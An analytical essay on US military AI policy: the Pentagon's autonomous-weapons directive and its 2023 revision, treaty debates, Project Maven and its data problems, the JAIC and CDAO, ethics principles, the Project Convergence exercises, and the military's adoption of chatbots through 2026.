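Russell wanted a treaty, which would be firmer than culture or policy. In the third part, Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, he told Freedberg that he feared small drones that could recognize a face and carry a few grams of explosive, because once someone has written the software, a government or terrorist group can copy it for free and attack as many people as it has drones. He was not too worried about robot tanks because, at about $9 million each, they are an expensive way to kill civilians. He thought the remaining obstacle to drone attacks was mass production, which a treaty could prevent. Scharre replied that jamming, nets and bullets all work against small drones, and that a bigger threat would bring more investment in defenses.

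The fourth part, Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban 'Killer Robots'?* (2019), discussed how a ban could be enforced. Scharre said inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a vehicle needs human permission to fire, and its owner can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. But he thought Russell's narrower ban on swarms was more feasible. Nobody could hide the production of millions of drones, and people could not approve a million targets one by one, so a stockpile of that size would be evidence of autonomy.

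This argument was clever in 2019, but the war in Ukraine has made it largely obsolete. Both sides have built millions of small drones, and human pilots have been able to fly most of them because an army uses its stock over months rather than in one attack. A huge stockpile therefore no longer implies autonomy. An inspector would again have to examine the software, which Scharre had hoped to avoid.

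Freedberg proposed the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model because its inspectors can investigate reported violations at short notice. To support the comparison, he wrongly claimed that only rogue states such as Syria and Iraq had used poison gas since the First World War. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Irakli Beridze, a veteran of the organization that enforces the convention, made the more useful point that the convention had needed the chemical industry's cooperation, and that winning over governments and drone makers would take years.

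Russia had violated an existing missile treaty, and China supported a ban only on using autonomous weapons, not on developing or producing them. Human Rights Watch (2019), which campaigns for a treaty, also accused China of playing both sides. But Klare (2018), in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'*, reported that the United States and Russia had together blocked binding limits at talks in Geneva. Russell called the American position "military suicide", arguing that a country that refuses to build a weapon should want to stop its enemies from building it.

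The United States had not renounced lethal autonomous weapons, which weakens that argument. Work did tell Freedberg that the Pentagon had no intention of pursuing them, and asked, "What commander would want that?" But an unnamed former defense official said Work and others were objecting to a machine that could revise its own objectives. The official did not want to rule out narrower AI that kills on a specific mission. Russell called the distinction "a deflection tactic", and the directive supports him, because it defines a drone that selects and attacks targets as autonomous whether or not it can change its goals.

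### The 2023 revision

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. The next month, in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, Freedberg explained why a longer policy might make approval easier. A full-page flowchart now showed officials whether a weapon needed review, and a permanent working group could advise them on how to get through it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought this was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they would know which criteria they had to meet. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, confirmed that it did not prohibit any particular weapon or cover early research and experiments.

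The Department of Defense's new *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) also widened the exemptions. Supervised autonomous weapons may now defend unmanned vehicles without senior review, provided that they select equipment, not people, as targets. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, imagined a robot dog with a cannon that wandered near enemy tanks and fought them in self-defense. He thought the exemption depended heavily on the meaning of "defending", and enemy tanks, though equipment, usually have people inside. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, noted that for unmanned vehicles the drafters had left out the condition that the weapon must be responding to a sudden or overwhelming attack.

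The other change lets a weapon defend a base or crewed vehicle from elsewhere on a network, with its supervisor at a distance. Freedberg wrote that if the network failed, such a weapon would still be allowed to fire with nobody watching. The danger he identified is real, but the directive doesn't make clear whether it permits this. The exemption covers only systems designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is hard to do when the network is down.

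Some changes made the policy stricter. A substantial modification to an approved weapon now requires a new review, and officials must document any decision that a weapon is exempt. Scharre thought the most significant clarification was the new definition of a "specific target group." The term covers a particular formation of tanks but not every tank of a given model, so a drone ordered to attack any tank of that model is autonomous. The unmanned wingman in Work's 2015 anecdote, which would scan a sector and launch at whatever failed to identify itself, is also autonomous.

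Any one of the officials involved can now request the waiver, whereas under the old text all three approving officials requested it. The waiver clause also no longer makes an exception for the legal review, which neither Freedberg nor Scharre mentioned. This change may have little practical effect, because another paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Freedberg that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". Human Rights Watch, where she also worked, objected that nobody had defined an "appropriate" level of human judgment, that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control", and that the policy did not bind the CIA. These objections are fair. The group's complaint about the new definition of "unintended engagements" is weaker. It argued that the definition might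 no longer cover harm from damage to civilian infrastructure, but its quotation stopped just before the part that covers unacceptable collateral damage.

In February 2023, the Biden administration launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding code offered in place of a treaty. Dozens of countries endorsed it. That August, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had signed the new directive, announced the Replicator program. She wanted thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. Hicks was now promoting autonomous systems while also deciding on waivers for autonomous weapons.

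### Whether the barrier still holds

In 2019 Freedberg warned that the Pentagon's leaders can change policy on their own because it is not law. The directive is now due for another revision. A White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Weaver (2026) seems to have described the same order on June 8 in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. If so, the deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public.

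The definitions do need some work. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons fit more than one category, depending on the mode a crew selects. But an update ordered as part of a push for speed could also loosen the rules. Congress may also set limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress in July, though a committee vote does not make the rules law.

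The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a more direct test of the culture. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it argued current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the software for any lawful purpose. By July, Breaking Defense was reporting that the Air Force wanted its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1.

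Even during the dispute, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, which is close to what Work and McCarthy had told Freedberg in 2019. The department may have objected mainly to a supplier setting any conditions. Still, it chose a public fight rather than promise in writing not to do something it said it did not want to do, so it is hard to keep treating its lack of interest as a dependable barrier.

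The Pentagon is also changing its institutions. It moved Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and proposed a large expansion of the group. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that calls for a nominee for commander by January 7 and initial operations by October 2027. The memo also sets a deadline for telling the services to create career fields in robotics. The officers Freedberg interviewed had risen by leading crews and valued what crews could do, but soon some officers' promotions will depend on unmanned systems.

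The new command could keep a human pilot in control of every drone, since unmanned drones don't have to be autonomous. But jamming can cut off the pilot, as it often has in Ukraine, and the drone must then either abort the attack or choose its own target. The command's stated mission is "winning the cost exchange," so its head will have a practical reason to prefer drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

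## How the Pentagon builds and uses AI, from Project Maven to chatbots

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first large attempt to teach software to recognize targets, which a drone must do before it can choose its own. Bob Work set up Maven in 2017 to search surveillance video, because American drones were recording far more of it than analysts could watch. Jack Shanahan ran Maven for two years before he became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). One of Freedberg's most informative articles draws on Shanahan's complaints about Maven.

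### Tapes and camels

In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's AI Problem Is 'Dirty' Data* (2019), Shanahan told Freedberg that his team had expected an easier job, because the military had tens of thousands of hours of video from real missions. But the video was on tapes that people had to collect, and the military threw away a lot of old footage. Civilian image libraries were no substitute, because their images were so clean that software trained on them failed in smoke, haze and cloud. Shanahan said some things, such as camels, also appeared too rarely in the military footage for the software to learn them.

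Next, people had to label tens of thousands, perhaps millions, of images so the software could learn to tell a camel from a pickup truck. A company might send this work abroad, but Maven could use only Americans with security clearances. Someone had to remove sensitive and graphic material before even they saw the images. Shanahan never got enough people from the intelligence agencies and had to hire contractors.

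He admitted that Maven's accuracy was about 50-50 at first. Freedberg did not explain what the figure measured. If half of the software's alerts were false, an analyst would check one false alert for every real one, which is still much better than watching hours of empty desert. But if the software missed half of what was there, the analyst would still have to watch all the video.

Shanahan fielded an imperfect product quickly and improved it with user feedback. By his account this mostly worked, though users became cynical if six months passed without an update. The head of Air Combat Command, who had less reason to defend the program, said publicly that he did not yet entirely trust its analysis.

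Software trained on ordinary camera images failed when Shanahan's team tried it on infrared images. Shanahan didn't think a new data standard would help, because the Pentagon already had more than a thousand standards and did not enforce them all. He wanted program managers to look after a weapon's data throughout the weapon's life, as they do its hardware.

Shanahan also needed somewhere to put the data. Freedberg thought that President Trump's quarrel with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had distracted people from the military's reason for wanting cloud computing, which was to share information during a fast-moving war. The Pentagon awarded its cloud contract, JEDI, to Microsoft in 2019, and Amazon challenged the award in court. Freedberg reported in Breaking Defense that Shanahan expected to wait "potentially many more months" and turned to an Air Force system. The Pentagon canceled JEDI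 in 2021. Freedberg also reported that future soldiers would have to download their intelligence and then disconnect, like a submarine diving. Engineers can use a cloud to train the software, but troops at the front may have to run it on data that is hours or days old.

The data is still dirty. In *Dirty Data*, Callahan, Canchola and colleagues (2026) examined Army records on 4,097 bulldozers and found that more than 82 percent of the 196,516 observations were useless. About 62 percent of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies, such as odometers that ran backward. Predicting mechanical breakdowns was among the JAIC's first projects, and software for that purpose depends on maintenance records like these, though errors in them are less dangerous than errors in targeting data.

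### Google leaves and comes back

Google supplied image recognition for Maven, but its employees objected. The Intercept (2018) reported that nearly a dozen had resigned and several thousand had signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". The company decided not to renew the contract and published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the work.

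That November Freedberg heard Walker speak in Washington, at an event he described as an "unlikely lovefest". In Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019), he reported that Walker called the withdrawal a one-time "reset" and said Google was "eager to do more". Shanahan was on stage too and, according to FedScoop, praised Google's products and said that some of its engineers had felt ostracized for working on Maven. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chairman who now chaired a Pentagon advisory board, also took part. All three men wanted the partnership to work, so their warmth was weak evidence of what Google's employees thought. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) noted that the company's work for the JAIC was in cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation, and that Walker did not promise to return to Maven.

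Walker's forecast was still right. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, according to Fortune (2026). By April 2026 the Pentagon could use Google's Gemini model in classified settings. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited a report that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, objected publicly that the company "can't veto usage", but there was no repeat of 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that industry-wide layoffs had weakened employees' leverage.

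The Pentagon also has more suppliers to choose from. AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI among the seven companies that agreed to work on classified networks. Anthropic is missing because of its dispute with the department, which was expelling it as a supplier in 2026. Anthropic had scruples about weapons, as did a supplier the Pentagon lost in 2018.

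### The JAIC and its successors

The JAIC opened in 2018 to spread AI across the armed forces. It began with low-risk projects, such as predicting helicopter engine failures. Shanahan planned software for 2020 that would turn soldiers' urgent radio calls for fire support into target data within seconds. Other software would match aircraft with targets, much as Uber matches drivers with passengers.

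The JAIC had little control over the services that would have to adopt these tools. Freedberg reported on a RAND study that recommended giving the JAIC more power over the services' AI budgets, and added that this was unsurprising, since the JAIC had commissioned the study. His own argument was better. He wrote that AI spending was so scattered that nobody was sure how much of it Congress had just approved for 2020.

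Nand Mulchandani, a software executive, became acting director when Shanahan retired in 2020. He told Freedberg that "Google and many others" were working with the center. According to the JAIC (2020), he also encouraged Pentagon employees to start small AI projects in their own offices, which he called "victory gardens" after the vegetable plots Americans planted in wartime. These projects were a cheap way to get people interested, but they could easily produce many more data formats. The idea therefore depended on the JAIC's planned Joint Common Foundation, a standard set of cloud tools that any AI project in the department could use.

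Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Schmidt as chairman and Work as vice chairman. Walker made his peace with the Pentagon at the commission's conference. Dakota Digital Academy's *AI SECURITY* attributes more than 19 provisions of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 to the commission's final report, but they must have come from its earlier reports, because the act became law two months before the final one appeared. Few advisory commissions have so much influence on legislation, and two committed advocates of military AI led this one.

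In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC with its chief data officer's staff, the Defense Digital Service and a data-analysis program called Advana to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), according to DefenseScoop. The merger made sense given what Shanahan had learned from Maven, because it put one office in charge of both the algorithms and the data they needed. The CDAO at first answered directly to the deputy secretary, but by August 2025 the Pentagon had put it under its research and engineering chief. Freedberg took this as a sign that AI had become an established part of the institution, though it could equally be a demotion.

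### Principles and decoys

In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI:

- responsible: people use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for what the AI does;
- equitable: developers take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias;
- traceable: staff understand the technology and can audit its data, design and methods;
- reliable: each system has defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life;
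- governable: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

Freedberg asked in the headline of Breaking Defense's *DoD Adopts AI Ethics Principles* how the Pentagon would enforce the principles. An advisory board had taken 15 months to agree on a draft, and Shanahan told reporters that "in some ways that was the easy part". Six months later the JAIC was still turning the principles into guidance. FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance* described the goal as a "shared vocabulary" for everyone from contracting officers to programmers. That is useful, but it doesn't give program managers grounds to reject a system. The requirement for an off switch is much easier to test than the one for "appropriate" judgment, and the word "appropriate" is also a problem in Directive 3000.09.

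It is especially hard to guarantee that an AI system will be reliable when an enemy is trying to make it fail. In Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* (2018), Freedberg explained that someone who knows what data a system learned from can work out its likely blind spots. An enemy who can tamper with that data may be able to teach the system falsehoods without the owner noticing. Militaries have long used camouflage and decoys to deceive people, but software can also make mistakes that no person would. In a well-known experiment, researchers put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and an image-recognition system mistook it for a speed limit sign.

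Deborah Frincke, then research director of the National Security Agency, described one defense, in which her agency let analysts mark each result with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and the software learned from their corrections. This works only if the analysts can spot the software's mistakes. An analyst fooled by the same decoy will confirm the error, and the software will learn it. Comparing readings from several kinds of sensor, which Freedberg also recommended, is probably safer, because a decoy that looks right on camera may be the wrong temperature.

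The United States could also exploit these weaknesses in its rivals' AI. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quoted American specialists who wanted to confuse Russian and Chinese machines before having to shoot at them. Nick Wager of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency thought a machine would be easier to defeat than a human. If he was right, an army that automates faster than its rival may give that rival an advantage, at least until the army's software becomes harder to fool.

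Software can also fail without enemy interference. An Air Force general described an experimental program that recognized targets well under perfect conditions but did very badly after a subtle change. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the true rate was nearer 25 percent. The false confidence was arguably worse than the errors, because it encourages automation bias.

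### Twenty seconds at Yuma

In September 2020 the Army tried to connect the whole chain from sensor to gun in an exercise called Project Convergence at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona. Troops had often needed tens of minutes to fire at a target after detecting it. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said the Army was having "some success" in doing it in less than 20 seconds. Satellite data went to a command post in Washington State, where software processed it and worked out which weapon to use.

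Stars and Stripes described one run:

1. Sensors on a satellite in low orbit spotted an object.
2. A program called Firestorm identified it as an enemy air-defense weapon, made it a priority and recommended a self-propelled howitzer.
3. A commander decided to strike.
4. The crew fired the howitzer.

This run took less than a minute. Most of the benefit came from eliminating a delay of tens of minutes. Going from 60 seconds to 20 matters less, because a howitzer shell needs more than a minute to reach a target 30 kilometers away. The commander in step 3 could use those 40 seconds to check what Firestorm had found.

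The chain also broke during the final demonstration, which Roque watched for the defense publication Janes. In *Lessons learned*, he reported multiple misfires in front of the Army's leaders, which prompted the service to consider changes to the network. According to Breaking Defense's *Kill Chain In The Sky With Data* (2020), the heat was bursting drones' tires, and some people were working 20 hours a day to make incompatible systems exchange data. Murray called the technologies "very immature" and said that programmers were rewriting code every night. He thought this would be normal in a future war, but an army under attack may not have time to do it.

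Murray also warned that enemy jamming and hacking would leave less bandwidth. Onboard processing could partly address that problem. C4ISRNET (2020) reported that a Gray Eagle drone at Yuma processed its own sensor data and identified a threat without sending the raw data to a command post. The drone also carried software from Project Maven.

The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* described a format of two sensors, two shooters and two targets. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who took over the JAIC that autumn, thought the Pentagon had to be more ambitious. In an article listed by Breaking Defense, Freedberg quoted him as saying that taking out ten targets in rapid succession was "awesome" but "not enough".

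### Fluent and wrong

Shanahan had to build Maven's training data almost from nothing, but anyone with a web browser could try a language model when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Craig Martell, who then ran the CDAO, worried about how convincing it was. "It speaks fluently and authoritatively," he said, according to Breaking Defense. "So you believe it even when it's wrong." Shanahan and Groen, both retired by then, told Freedberg that generative AI was too promising to ignore but that its tendency to make things up was, for the moment, "a showstopper".

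In August 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima, led by the CDAO, to assess possible uses of generative AI and coordinate them across the department. The task force ended at the end of 2024, and a new group took over to speed up adoption.

Freedberg reported in Breaking Defense's *Artificial intelligence is everywhere* (2025), a review of the year that also appears under his byline in the publication's *2025 Review 2026 Look Ahead*, that some military tools restrain a language model by combining it with more traditional software. In a simple version, the model turns an officer's question into a database query, the database returns the answer, and the model puts it into a sentence. Because the facts come from the database, the model is less likely to invent them. It can still misunderstand the question, though, and errors in the database, such as those in the Army's bulldozer records, would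 carry over into a fluently worded answer.

Freedberg was more worried about AI plans that looked plausible but could not work. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, officers produced three plans in 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds. He correctly calculated that the AI was 400 times faster per plan. But some of its plans would have failed because it had ignored details such as which sensors work in which weather. If an officer needed one minute to check each plan, the AI's ten plans would take a little over ten minutes, and it would be only about five times faster, or less once the officer had thrown out the bad ones. Freedberg gave no error rate for the AI or the officers, so his article does not show which planned better.

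Traditional software could also help here, since a table of sensors and weather conditions would catch that mistake instantly, but it would miss any mistake that nobody thought to put in the table.

His review also covered the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over much of Maven. The agency was distributing intelligence reports that, in its director's words, "no human hands" had touched, and it used a special template so that readers could tell. This warning is accurate, but readers who have no time to examine the underlying images can do little with it.

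### Two million users and a war

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial language models, starting with Gemini. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. ChatGPT did not arrive until August, after months of security testing, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Breaking Defense reported in February that the site claimed 1.1 million unique users, and it now has more than two million users a week. The weekly figure is more impressive because the earlier one would have included people who tried the site only once.

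The Pentagon went ahead with chatbots despite a flaw once called a showstopper. Models make things up much less often than they did in 2023, and GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, where many mistakes do little harm. But Martell worried that people would believe the false answers, and people have less reason to check a tool that is usually right. If each of two million users accepted just one false answer a year, that would still be nearly 40,000 a week. CNAS (2026) warned of a subtler problem, in which a model may select information that confirms what an analyst already believes about the enemy. Traditional software is little help with this, because every item the model selects can be true.

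In January 2026 Hegseth changed the department's definition of "responsible AI" to truthful AI that the military uses securely and within the law, without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications. Truthfulness is a reasonable requirement, and it overlaps with the 2020 principle of reliability. But the new definition omits much of what made the 2020 principles useful to engineers, including the requirements for an audit trail and an off switch.

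The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts. Other offices also test and review AI, but this staffing level is still a poor answer to the question Freedberg asked about enforcement in 2020. The Pentagon was nonetheless interested in recruiting. Freedberg's author page at Breaking Defense includes a story about War Force, a new hiring drive intended to attract AI talent.

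The US military also used the Maven Smart System in its 2026 campaign against Iran. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and assign targets. A publication by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, cites an update in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, put the number of targets struck at 5,500. The Army had struggled with two targets at Yuma. A commander could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike whether each check took ten minutes or ten seconds. At ten minutes per target, checking 5,500 would take about 920 hours, or less than 20 hours each for a staff of 50. At ten seconds, one officer could approve them all in about 15 hours.
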